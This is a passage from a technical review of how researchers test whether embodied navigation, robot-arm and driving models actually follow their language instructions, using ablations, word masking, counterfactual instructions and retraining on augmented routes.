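Training an agent without language measures how often it can succeed using only the routes and buildings, but it doesn't show how a model trained with instructions succeeds. Even if an agent that never had any text succeeds in 17% of episodes, an agent with text may still succeed only by following the instruction.

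Removing the text at test time evaluates the ordinary model, but on a kind of input that was absent from its training. A network that always received about 30 words may behave senselessly when it receives none, for example by stopping at once, even if its learned habits would otherwise have led it to the goal. A large drop in performance can therefore mean that the model needed the information, or only that the input was unfamiliar. A small drop is easier to interpret, because the model evidently could do without the text.

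Thomason and colleagues replaced the instruction or the images with zeros in both training and testing, and kept the size and structure of the network the same. Every trained agent also received its previous action and a list of the moves currently possible. The table shows success rates on R2R in buildings seen during training and in new ones.

| Agent | Teacher forcing, familiar | Teacher forcing, new | Student forcing, familiar | Student forcing, new |
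|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| No language | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| No images | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Random heading (untrained) | 15.9% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In familiar buildings, the student-forced agent without language achieved nearly 80% of the full model's success rate. It may have learned where routes from a given room usually end. In new buildings it did worse than walking in a random direction, so whatever it had learned didn't transfer. The full model's success rate there was also low, at 21.8%, which limits what a comparison there can show.

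In the same study, removing the question greatly reduced success on one other task but made almost no difference on another. In the first, an agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave, depending on the question. In familiar kitchens it succeeded 77.7% of the time with the question and 35.6% without it, which is about what it would get by always heading for the same one of the three. In the second, an agent had to walk up to the object that a question asked about. When it started 30 actions away, it ended an average of 4.17 metres from the object with the question and 4.11 metres without it. Thomason and colleagues suggest that this agent was not using the language at all.

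Later benchmarks differ in how much an agent can achieve without instructions. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) moved R2R's routes into continuous space. An agent trained without instructions succeeded in 17% of episodes, compared with about a third for their best agent with instructions. They attribute the 17% to regularities that the routes share. The agent that Ku and colleagues trained without language could exploit almost nothing in RxR's more varied routes. On the household tasks in *ALFRED* (2019), the agent without language met some of the goal conditions by handling objects it knew from training.

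*Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026) also found that agents trained without instructions had lower success rates than agents trained with them. But the instruction in that task specifies the goal, so a model that only plans a path to the destination would show the same drop.

Removing the images instead tests how well an agent can navigate without seeing its surroundings. Hu and colleagues trained two agents without visual features, and their best success rates in new R2R buildings were 35.2% and 39.7%, compared with 29.0% and 40.5% with images. Both agents still had some information about the layout, because they could choose only among neighbouring points on the building's graph. If an instruction says to turn left at the couch and the graph has only one left turn, the agent can follow it without seeing the couch.

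### Masking words in a trained model's instruction

The usual way to control for the effect of unfamiliar input is to substitute an unrelated instruction of similar length from another route. This instruction resembles the training text but doesn't describe the current route. Jain and colleagues used this control on R4R. However, a model that follows the unrelated instruction will go the wrong way, and may score lower than it would by relying only on learned route preferences.

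When a test removes only some of the words, the matching control removes the same number of words at random. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) used this control in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, with agents trained on intact instructions. They masked either all nouns, which they treated as object words, or all direction words, such as "left" and "stop". The table shows how far the success rates of four of their indoor agents fell, relative to each agent's normal rate.

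| Agent | Dataset | Object words | As many random words | Direction words | As many random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | R2R | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| PREVALENT | R2R | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT | RxR | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |

EnvDrop loses 36% when object words are removed, but most of that loss also occurs when random words are removed, so only 5 points are specific to object words. Without the random-word control, the 36% loss would suggest that EnvDrop relies heavily on objects.

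Direction words mattered more on RxR. EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL differ only in how they encode images, yet masking direction words lowered EnvDrop's score on R2R by 12 points more than the control did, and CLIP-ViL's score on RxR by 25 points more. Zhu, Qi and colleagues suggest that RxR's indirect routes force agents to use directions. This is plausible, but RxR's instructions are also nearly four times as long as R2R's. Masking removes about seven direction words from each RxR instruction, compared with two in R2R, and the longer routes give an agent more chances to go wrong.

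Number words such as "second" seemed to matter little. On RxR instructions that contained numbers, masking the number words lowered success by 4% to 5%, while masking random words lowered it by 3% to 6%.

When Zhu, Qi and colleagues blanked out the mentioned objects in the images, EnvDrop lost 10%, compared with 36% when the objects' names were hidden in the instruction. If the agent used each name only to find that object, the two losses should be similar. Either the names also helped in other ways, or much of the larger loss came from the damage to the text.

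In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) swapped "left" and "right" throughout R2R instructions and compared two kinds of agent. Recurrent-VLN-BERT chooses one move at a time, while VLN-BERT scores up to 30 complete paths against the instruction and picks the best match without walking any of them.

| Change to the text | Recurrent-VLN-BERT | VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 55.9% |
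| Nouns masked | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 46.7% | 56.1% |

Swapping the words lowered the walking agent's score twice as much as masking them did. The agent probably followed some of the false directions, so the lower score would be evidence that it follows instructions. The swap had little effect on VLN-BERT. Hahn and colleagues think an agent that sees the whole path in advance can match nouns to pictures and ignore the directions.

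VLN-BERT still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes when all language was masked. Hahn and colleagues take this as evidence of bias in the dataset, but the instructions may still have influenced the result through the candidate paths. In the standard setup, a separate agent processes the instruction and then proposes the paths that VLN-BERT chooses from. If that agent had intact instructions in this test, the paths already reflected the text, and the 30.2% does not measure performance without language.

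### Pretraining on nonsense

Corrupted text can also go into the training data. In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?*, Zhu, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this with two agents, HAMT and VLN-BERT. Both agents first pretrain on pairs of routes and instructions, with exercises such as filling in masked words, then learn to navigate from human instructions during fine-tuning. The researchers corrupted only the pretraining text and measured success in new R2R buildings.

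| Text in pretraining | HAMT | VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| All words shuffled | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Instructions from random other routes | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Empty | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| No pretraining | 45.8% | 44.3% |

Pretraining on unrelated instructions worked better than no pretraining, while pretraining on empty ones worked far worse. Zhu, Singh and colleagues think pretraining on empty text damages the part of the network that processes language so badly that fine-tuning can't repair it. So an empty instruction is not a neutral substitute for a real one, even in training.

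The results show that pretraining benefits more from having many routes than from having accurate descriptions. They do not show that the finished agents ignored their instructions, since fine-tuning still used correct text. A harsher version of the experiment tests this more directly by shuffling all words in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When tested on normal instructions, HAMT then succeeded in 50.0% of episodes and VLN-BERT in 48.3%. These agents could not have learned that "left, then right" differs from "right, then left", yet their success rates fell by only 6 to 8 points. This suggests that R2R rarely requires an agent to know the word order of its instruction.

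### Deleting words for four models of 2026

The agents in these older studies were small by present standards. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent agents: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. All four build on vision-language models, which are large networks pretrained on images and text. Their published success rates on R2R-CE are about 54% for NaVILA and about 65% for the other three.

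Instead of counting successes, Makowski and colleagues measured how much the next few moves change when words disappear. They adapted the Interventional Significance Score, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had introduced in *Embodied Interpretability* for robot arms. For words, it works as follows:

1. Place the model at a point on a route and record its next few moves.
2. Delete a group of one, three or five words from the instruction, and leave the images and the rest of the prompt alone.
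3. Run the model again from the same point.
4. After each move, compare the robot's position and heading in the two runs, and average the differences over the moves.
5. Repeat with other groups of words. A word's score is the average over the deletions that included it.

For one deletion and h moves, the score is

```
score = (1/h) · sum over moves of [ squared position error + λ · heading difference ]
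```

where the position error is averaged over the two coordinates, and λ makes one unit of turning count as much as one forward step. Suppose that a model makes a single move, steps are 0.25 metres and turns are 15 degrees:

| Move with full text | Move after deletion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Stop | 0.03 |
| Forward | Left | 0.28 |
| Forward | Right | 0.28 |
| Left | Right | 0.50 |

The formula does not include the correct move, so a deletion that makes the model turn left by mistake gets the same score as one that corrects a mistake. Stopping early barely affects the score, even though it ends the walk.

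Zhang and colleagues define the score by replacing a token with an average one, so that the input stays close to the data the model was trained on. Makowski and colleagues deleted words instead, so some of the changes may be caused by broken sentences.

They also marked the part of each instruction that mattered for the next decision, for example "go down the stairs and turn right". Then they checked whether the highest-scoring word was in that part. The last column below gives the success rate in their own runs with intact input.

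| Model | No deletion changed anything | Top word in the relevant part | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwareVLN | 48.2% | 41.7% | 58.2% |
| CorrectNav | 32.4% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| DualVLN | 20.4% | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| NaVILA | 2.8% | 34.3% | 50.0% |

Makowski and colleagues report 100 samples, but their percentages are consistent with 108. If the total was 108, deletion had no effect in 52 samples for AwareVLN and 3 for NaVILA.

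They found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success. In the table, the two least sensitive models have the highest success rates, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and their success rates are close together. A real trend would not be surprising, because a model that sometimes misreads its instruction can do better on shortest-path routes by relying on it less.

The clearest mismatch between how much a model's next moves changed and how often it succeeded came from a test on images. Makowski and colleagues blurred the models' stored views, starting with the oldest. This changed CorrectNav's next moves considerably and AwareVLN's less. But when the models navigated whole routes with 90% of the stored views blurred, CorrectNav's success rate fell only to 35.8%, while AwareVLN's fell to 15.7%. The researchers conclude that success depends mostly on whether a model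 can recover by using its other inputs.

The researchers also replaced words with antonyms, because a model can often guess a deleted word from its neighbours. They corrupted progressively more of the instruction, starting from the beginning, while keeping the model on the reference route. If a model keeps track of its place in the text, corrupting the opening should affect its early moves but not its late ones. CorrectNav and DualVLN showed this pattern. NaVILA was sensitive to corruption early in the route and much less so later, which suggests that the instruction shaped its first choices and the images shaped most of the later ones. AwareVLN became unstable near the end of routes regardless of how much of the text was corrupt, and the researchers could not explain why.

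### Why a changed move is not a correct one

NaVILA's moves changed in nearly every sample, but the most influential word was in the relevant part of the instruction only about a third of the time. For its top 15 words, about half of a typical R2R instruction, the share was 29.5%, so the most influential word was hardly more likely to be relevant than the top 15 overall. Makowski and colleagues read NaVILA's sensitivity as dependence on the current step of the instruction, but these figures fit that reading poorly. They do note that models often reacted to a related phrase elsewhere in the text, which counts as a miss.

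The comparison between models may also depend on how samples with no change are scored. If they were counted as misses, then among only the samples where deletion had an effect, AwareVLN's top word was relevant in 45 of 56, or 80%, and NaVILA's figure would be 35%. AwareVLN would then be the model that deletion affects least often, but whose top word is most often relevant when deletion does have an effect.

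A model can react strongly to a new wording even when the request stays the same. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) tested a model that steers an endoscope towards a target named in words. Keeping the images and random noise fixed, the researchers compared the model's actions under its normal instruction with those under an empty one, a shuffled one and a new sentence. In one task, the new sentence asked for the same target in different words, yet it changed the actions by 58.1 units on average, more than the empty instruction did (43.4). The size of the change does not show whether the model still reached the target by another path. The researchers used separate trials with competing targets to test whether it finds the one requested.

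Insensitivity to a deletion is just as ambiguous, because route descriptions contain redundant cues. In "leave the bedroom, turn right, walk past the piano", a model that can see the piano can choose the correct turn from either "right" or "piano". Deleting only one of these words leaves its moves unchanged, so both score zero even if the model would fail with both deleted. Makowski and colleagues give this explanation for AwareVLN's many unchanged samples. Deleting up to five words at once catches some of these cases, but leaves about 24 words in a typical R2R instruction.

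Some words in an instruction don't affect the route. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that masks only words such as "the" and adjectives with little spatial meaning, and a model passes if its behaviour doesn't change. Halfway down a corridor, the right move is forward whatever the instruction is, so a sample taken there can't show whether the model is using it.

Testing with an alternative route avoids most of these problems. The instruction is intact, so the input is no stranger than usual, and the described route defines which moves are correct. The test can also distinguish a destination planner from a step follower, which removal can't. If an evaluator shortens the hall instruction to "stop in the library", both models may sensibly walk through the hall. The step follower's success then shows only that the destination was sufficient, not that it ignores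 the other words when it has them. With the full gallery instruction, the two models go different ways at the first turn.

Removing words is still useful for finding out which ones a model needs, and it is more informative when the instruction describes a detour. Makowski and colleagues took their samples from R2R-CE, where the described route and the default route mostly coincide, so a model whose move doesn't change after the removal could be following either the instruction or its default. Suppose instead that a model correctly takes the gallery route, and the evaluator then deletes "turn left" and "go through the dining room". If the model switches to the hall, those words were keeping it off its default route. If it still takes the gallery, the words "along the gallery" were enough. Similarly, when Jain and colleagues cut instructions to the last five tokens, the results of their two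 agents differed only on R4R's indirect routes.

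## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

The route pair is a special case of a more general test. A tester keeps the starting position, images and episode history fixed, gives the model two different instructions, and records whether its behaviour changes to match. In a route pair, both instructions lead to the same goal. Most researchers who use the general form also let the goal change, and they have applied it to robot arms and cars as well as indoor navigation.

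*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that ignores its instruction will fail at least one of two runs in the same scene if no single path can satisfy both instructions. An example is turning left and going straight on at the same junction. The model's other inputs are the same in both runs, so it takes the same path each time. It can still succeed in half of all single runs. The proof also requires any random choices inside the model to be the same in both runs. A model that ignored the instruction and picked one of the two paths by coin flip in each run would succeed in both runs for 25% of pairs. A tester therefore has to fix the randomness, or repeat runs with one instruction to see how much the behaviour varies when the instruction doesn't change.

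*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the design by keeping a robot's instruction fixed, such as to move an object to the left, and removing or swapping the images. If the arm's direction then changes with the image, the model is probably relying on visual cues instead of the words.

### A turn added to the end of a walk

*Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* applies the general test to single navigation moves. RxR records where its annotators were when they said each word, so the researchers could cut a walk and its instruction off at the same point. They then added a short sentence to the instruction, such as "turn right and walk forward". They forced the agent to follow the recorded walk up to the cut, then recorded the probability it gave to stopping and to moving to each neighbouring point, with and without the added sentence.

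They kept only places with at least one neighbour in the requested direction and at least two elsewhere, so the agent always had a real choice. This left between 3,091 and 6,745 episodes for each direction. For HAMT, one of the strongest agents of its time, the added sentence raised the probability of moving in the requested direction by these amounts:

| Direction requested | Rise in probability |
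|---|---|
| Forward | 16 points |
| Left | 38 points |
| Right | 44 points |
| Back left | 43 points |
| Back right | 48 points |
| Backward | 16 points |

Part of each rise occurred simply because the added sentence gave the agent further to go. Without that sentence the instruction was already complete, so HAMT stopped about 65% of the time. Adding it lowered this to about 19%, which moved probability to the neighbouring points. But an agent that merely resumed walking would mostly have gone forward, whichever direction the sentence gave, so the large rises for the four turns are good evidence that HAMT used the words "left" and "right".

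HAMT's remaining bias towards going forward probably came from the training walks, in which 34% of moves changed the heading by less than 15 degrees. HAMT assigned an average of only 43.7% of its probability to a correct neighbour in the turn episodes. A model can therefore respond strongly to an instruction and still often fail to follow it, although an agent that always takes its most probable move could be right more than 43.7% of the time.

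The researchers also added sentences about objects and rooms, and tested two older agents. Each score is the average probability an agent gave to a correct move.

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| EnvDrop with CLIP image features | 66.8% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 26.8% |
| HAMT | 71.7% | 43.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

HAMT performs best of the three agents on RxR overall, but it is no better than the second agent at heading for objects or rooms. Instructions like "Walk towards the chair" lowered its probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, but raised its probability of moving within 15 degrees of the object by only 7 percentage points. A simple rule biased towards whatever lies ahead produced a similar spread of errors. Naming a room in the next position brought HAMT 0.26 metres closer to it on average, while naming one further away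 had little or no effect.

In the building with the hall and the gallery, an agent like this would probably make better use of "turn left" than of "go through the dining room". The test can't show how it would handle the whole instruction, because it covers only one move and the relevant sentence always comes last, so the agent doesn't have to work out which part of a long text applies to its position.

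### A robot arm told to do a different task

Fang and colleagues built a much larger same-scene test for robot arms, LIBERO-CF. It is based on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks that researchers commonly use to train and test such models. In most of LIBERO, each arrangement of objects has only one task, so a model that has learned to pick up the bowl in a certain scene can keep doing so without using the instruction.

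They first ran three models on LIBERO's standard tasks, with the instruction and with no language at all. One of them, pi-0.5, succeeded in 96.9% of trials with the instruction and 51.7% without it. The loss was smaller in *LangForce* (2026), which compared models trained with and without language. Over 24 kitchen tasks, the model trained with language succeeded in 47.8% of trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in 44.6%.

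LIBERO-CF then keeps LIBERO's layouts and assigns a different task that is also feasible there. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) has the arm use objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object as the target.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and involves new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) uses objects that were absent from the training demonstrations.

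Each model had 50 trials at each task. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the arm completed the instructed task. They recorded the same two things for the task the model had learned in that scene. Their "faithful" rate, which covers the instructed task, is therefore a follow rate, and their "biased" rate, which covers the learned task, is a default rate. The table gives completion rates, averaged over the suites.

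| Model | Standard task | Standard task, no language | New task: followed | New task: did trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A fourth model, X-VLA, followed the new instruction in 13.8% of trials and did the trained task in 39.3%. All four models did the trained task far more often than the instructed one, and did it competently. Pi-0.5 followed the new instruction most often on CF-Spatial (24.4%) and least often on CF-Object (5.8%).

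The pi-0 row suggests that removing the instruction can make a model seem to depend more on the instruction's meaning than it does. Pi-0 completed only 18.5% of standard tasks without language, but when the instruction described another task, it still carried out the trained one 45.0% of the time. These figures come from different sets of trials, so they aren't strictly comparable. But an empty instruction may have disrupted pi-0, while an ordinary sentence was enough to start the trained routine regardless of its meaning.

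Results from LIBERO-Goal, one suite in the standard benchmark, suggest the opposite. In this suite, the scene stays the same and only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Pi-0.5 succeeded in 98.0% of trials with the instruction and 10.2% without it, and the other two models showed the same pattern. So these models can use the instruction to choose between tasks in one scene, at least when training included demonstrations of each task. On LIBERO-CF, they failed to do this for tasks they had not been trained on in that scene.

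### Habit or lack of skill

The high default rates suggest habit, but a model that lacks the skill to grasp a new object might also fall back on the most similar action it has learned. Fang and colleagues controlled for this by removing the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes. The arms then touched the right object more often and completed more tasks.

| Model | Success, trained object present | Success, trained object removed |
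|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| pi-0 | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| pi-0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The average doubled even though the models had gained no skill, so in at least some of the original failures the model could have done what the instruction described but did something else. For pi-0.5, this was true of about 30 of every 100 trials. The model still failed in 45.6% of trials when the trained task was no longer possible, and lack of skill is the more likely explanation for many of those failures.

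The mixture model's predictions can be roughly checked against how often each policy touched the trained object. If success without the trained object measures competence, pi-0.5 used its instruction in 24.4/54.4, or 45%, of the original trials and defaulted in the other 55%. It touched the trained object in 61.3%. The same calculation predicts default rates of 33% for pi-0 and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the trained object in 37.1% and 84.7% of trials. The predictions are close enough to these rates to suggest that defaulting to the trained object and limited skill together explain most of the results.

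For OpenVLA-OFT, the second column matters more than the difference, because the model failed six times in seven even with its default object removed. Taking its 0.4% score on the whole benchmark alone would therefore overstate how much ignoring the instruction contributes to its failures. Removing the object also doesn't test habit alone, since a scene with one fewer object is easier to interpret, and a model that grabs whatever is left will sometimes pick the right object by luck. Running the same reduced scenes without any instruction would show how often that happens.

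Real objects offer a cleaner control. Fang and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In one scene, the robot had to pick up a can of Coke, Sprite or Fanta, which takes the same movement in each case. Although most of the training was on Coke, the robot reached for the Sprite in all ten trials when told to, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. In another scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and most of the training was on the middle one. The robot reached for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left cup, and in seven of ten when told to take the right. It completed every one of those wrong grasps, so clumsiness does not explain the errors. The robot could follow a product name despite the uneven training, but it mostly failed to follow a word for position.

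This result is less worrying for navigation because "left" works differently there. "Turn left" directly names a movement, while "the cup on the left" requires comparing three objects. HAMT also responded to turns much more than to objects.

### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues' proposed correction, counterfactual action guidance, needs no change to the trained model. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction and another without it. The difference between them estimates what the words contributed, and the system enlarges it:

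```
action = a_without + w · (a_with - a_without)
```

When w is 1, this is the model's ordinary action. Suppose that without an instruction an arm would move 2 centimetres to the right, towards the trained object, and that an instruction to take an object on the left reduces this to 0.5 centimetres. The instruction has shifted the movement by 1.5 centimetres, but the arm still moves right. With w at 1.5, the arm moves 2 - 1.5 × 1.5 = -0.25 centimetres, which is slightly to the left. With w at 3, it moves 2.5 centimetres to the left. Raising w has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the model's action at all.

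The action without an instruction can come from the same model with its text input deleted, which requires no extra training, or from a second model trained only on images. The table shows the effect of both on pi-0.5, with w at 1.5.

| Version of pi-0.5 | Followed | Did trained task | Touched right object | Touched trained object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.2% | 60.9% | 30.8% | 65.6% |
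| Guided, text deleted | 16.8% | 43.5% | 40.5% | 59.8% |
| Guided, second model | 21.7% | 36.2% | 46.3% | 52.2% |

With the second model, the default rate fell by 24.7 points but the follow rate rose by only 8.5, so most of the trials that stopped defaulting did not become correct. The arm still touched the trained object in 52.2% of trials, so part of the fall in the default rate probably comes from failing at the old task rather than choosing the new one. The gap was larger for OpenVLA-OFT. With w at 3 and a second model, its default rate dropped from 78.6% to 41.0%, but its follow rate reached only 2.1%. Judging by the default rate alone would make the method seem to work well on that model.

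Fang and colleagues also found that too large a w makes movements inaccurate, and they acknowledge that guidance can't supply a missing skill. On the real robot, where pi-0.5 already had most of the skills, the success rate rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Two computations per action increased the delay from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

In navigation, deleting the whole instruction would also delete the destination, so the enlarged difference would push the model towards the library as much as towards the gallery. To strengthen the route specifically, one could compare the full instruction with a version that names only the library.

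### Instructions that a driver would not normally receive

Driving models have the same problem as LIBERO's when researchers write instructions to fit recorded drives. If the light is red and the instruction is to stop, a model can choose the action from the picture alone. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a task called Action Dreaming. They took saved moments from a driving simulator and computed several other actions the car could have taken next, with the surrounding traffic moving as recorded. They gave each alternative its own instruction, so the same picture was paired with several different actions.

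The instructions cover speeding up, slowing down, reaching a given speed, changing lane and driving towards an object. Some would cause a crash, so the model only predicts a path and the car never follows it. Each category has its own rule for success. A lane change counts if the predicted path ends nearer to the end of the alternative path than to the end of the original. Slowing down counts if the predicted speed falls fast enough.

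SimLingo, the model trained on these alternatives, succeeded in 72.96% of cases in a simulated town it had not trained on. Renz and colleagues report a 28.22% success rate for a baseline trained only on the simulator's standard commands, though their breakdown by category averages 24.52%. In that breakdown, the baseline succeeded in 56.45% of requests to go faster and 3.23% of requests to change lane. A car that was about to accelerate anyway can meet the first request without using the instruction, but a lane change doesn't count as a success if the car stays on its original path. The baseline had also never seen most of these kinds of instruction, so its failures may reflect unfamiliar language as much as a tendency to drive as usual. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average of 87.16% over six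 categories, compared with 70.11% for its own baseline.

SimLingo followed instructions at very different rates in other tests. *Commit2Drive* (2026) gave it instructions to stop, slow down or speed up at 4,865 moments from its own simulated drives, and its plans complied 99.6%, 94.1% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. But when You and colleagues had it drive 192 pairs of opposed instructions to completion, it succeeded at both instructions in only two pairs (1.04%).

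The second test, by You and colleagues, is much harder. It has 64 pairs of tasks, each in three wordings, including parking in a numbered space and keeping to a speed over a whole stretch of road. A separate driver with full information had shown that both tasks in each pair were possible. The car has to finish the manoeuvre, and a model can adjust its plan in the right direction for a few seconds and still fail to do so. SimLingo completed only 7.81% of the single instructions, so its low score on pairs is weak evidence of whether it ignored them.

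The same caution applies to You and colleagues' main finding. Across six systems, 93.2% of successful runs (110 of 118) had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction. They describe this as models repeating one preferred behaviour. However, a system that rarely succeeds will rarely complete both runs in a pair. If each system's successes had fallen at random across the pairs, the six together would have completed about five pairs, and they completed four. A model that took every instruction into account but drove badly would therefore produce much the same figure.

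Two of their other results are better evidence of habit. LMDrive completed 14 instructions in all three wordings, so it could handle those scenes reliably, yet it never completed the opposite instruction in the same wording. On 441 instruction pairs from recorded real drives, the two reference paths were 3.96 metres apart on average, but four models' predictions for the two instructions differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

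Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, come closest to testing the choice of a route. They recorded a car approaching 117 real junctions, 321 times in all. They then froze the recording at set distances from the stop line and requested the legal manoeuvres that the driver had not made. Besides accuracy, they report

```
gain = accuracy with the instruction - accuracy of the no-instruction prediction
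```

where both terms use the same requested manoeuvres. The gain removes the credit that a model gets when its default happens to match the request.

| Model | Accuracy at 15 m | Gain | Accuracy at 5 m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 29% | 0 | 27% | 0 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, further trained | 55% | +31 | 25% | +18 |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence | 43% | +19 | 34% | +21 |
| Qwen-Drive, fixed command | 78% | +54 | 89% | +77 |

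Impromptu VLA, which its developers had not trained on instructions, got more than a quarter of the requests right without using any of them. Qwen-Drive followed the instruction far more often when it also received a fixed command for left, right or straight on. It could evidently plan the requested turns, so many of its failures with a sentence alone came from difficulty translating the words into the right turn.

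At the stop line, Alpamayo's accuracy fell to 4%. By then the recording showed the car already slowing or steering for the turn its driver made. When Martinez-Sanchez and Greer repeated a single frame, as if the car were parked, the gain rose from 3 points to 15. Keeping the history fixed also keeps any clues to the original action, and a test that starts partway through a recorded walk has the same weakness.

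On ordinary drives with a passenger giving directions, deleting the directions hardly changed the same model's average error (0.693 metres with them and 0.686 without). Its behaviour at the junctions showed that it was sensitive to instructions, but on these drives the road and the car's motion usually implied the same action as the directions.

Following more instructions isn't always better, because refusing may be the right response when the scene doesn't support a request. *Cartender* (2026) reports that a driving model carried out 53.36% of such requests, and that checking whether the request fit the scene reduced this to 14.18%.

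### Another goal is not another way to the goal

A model can pass many of these tests by using only part of its instruction. The table covers a model that uses only the words for the goal, as the destination planner does, and one that uses only turn words.

| Test | What the instructions change | Could goal words be enough? | Could turn words be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn added to a walk | Next move | No | Yes |
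| New task for a robot arm | Usually the object or its destination | Usually | No |
| Other turn at a junction | Next manoeuvre | No | Yes |
| Hall or gallery | Way to the same library | No | Yes |

If pi-0.5 had passed every task in LIBERO-CF, that would have shown that it identifies the object it is told to use, but it would have been little evidence that a navigator follows the route described to it. Its failures aren't direct evidence that a navigator ignores the route either, because a model can largely ignore the goal and still respond to the route. HAMT responded strongly to turns and barely to objects, as a first-turn reader would.

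The default rates also depend on the setting. LIBERO-CF uses scenes in which the models were trained repeatedly on one task. Most navigation tests take place in new buildings, where a model has not learned a route and can only follow general tendencies, such as going forward or heading directly for the goal. The nearest equivalent of pi-0.5's 60.9% would be the rate at which a model repeats a learned route in a building from its training data.

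One of the smaller experiments by Fang et al. is closer to a route pair. They trained the robot to put an apple on a tray and then a banana, then asked it to place the banana first. Both orders end with the same fruit on the same tray, so scoring only the final state could not distinguish them. The robot often put the apple down first anyway. When told to move only the apple, it frequently went on to move the banana. You et al. also included ordered visits, such as driving to one parking space and then another, but no system completed any of them, so those trials can't show whether the failures came from habit or inability.

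LIBERO-Goal suggests why models may find it harder to follow a different route to the same goal than to pursue a different goal. Its models learned to use the instructions because only the instructions distinguished the tasks in training. R2R's routes are shortest paths, so a model trained on them has reason to use the words about the destination but not the words about the route. It could do well whenever a new instruction names a new destination and still take the hall whenever it is told to use the gallery.

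A same-scene test for routes therefore needs a different baseline from the one Martinez-Sanchez and Greer used, because a model could improve on having no instruction just by being told the destination. A tester could instead compare "go through the gallery to the library" with "go to the library". If the model takes the hall under the short instruction and the gallery under the long one, the words "through the gallery" changed its route.

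## Changing the training routes

The tests so far examine a finished model. Researchers can also change a model's training routes, retrain it and repeat the tests to help find out where a shortcut comes from. If a model takes the hall because every training route was the shortest one, training it in scenes where only the instruction decides the route should raise its follow rate on gallery instructions and lower its default rate.

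### New instructions for recorded journeys

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tried this with recorded journeys of real robots. They start from the observation that a model has no reason to use its instruction if it can predict the right action from the image alone. They express this as a bound:

```
I(action; instruction | image)  ≥  H(command | image) - H(command | instruction, image)
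```

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the image is known. H is uncertainty, measured in bits, and a command is a simple order such as "turn left". If every training journey out of the bedroom turns right, the image alone determines the command, so both terms on the right are zero and the bound is zero. If half turn left and the instruction always makes the direction clear, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the bound is 1 bit. If one instruction in nine names the wrong turn, the second term rises to about half a bit, which lowers the bound to about half a bit.

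CAST adds the missing turns without driving the robot again:

1. A program labels each stretch of a journey with one of six commands (turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward, stop), based on how the robot moved.
2. A vision-language model looks at the images and writes instructions that describe the journey. In a second pass, it drops those that contradict the commands.
3. At the points between stretches, the vision-language model proposes other instructions that the robot could have carried out from there, and names the command that fits each one.
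4. A small policy that has learned only the six commands generates a movement for the chosen command.
5. The new instruction and movement join the training data as a branch off the original journey, and the researchers fine-tune a model with 3 billion parameters on the whole set.

Glossop and colleagues tested the resulting model on 27 instructions in an office, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. The main comparison is with a standard model trained on the same journeys and the instructions from step 2, but not on any counterfactual ones. They also trained a smaller network on the CAST data and tested a planner in which a vision-language model picks one of the six commands at each step.

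| Type of instruction | CAST model | Standard model | Smaller network, CAST data | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 53% | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Move along or between things | 60% | 4% | 18% | 18% |
| Use a position, such as "left of" | 38% | 31% | 40% | 24% |
| All | 50% | 17% | 33% | 19% |

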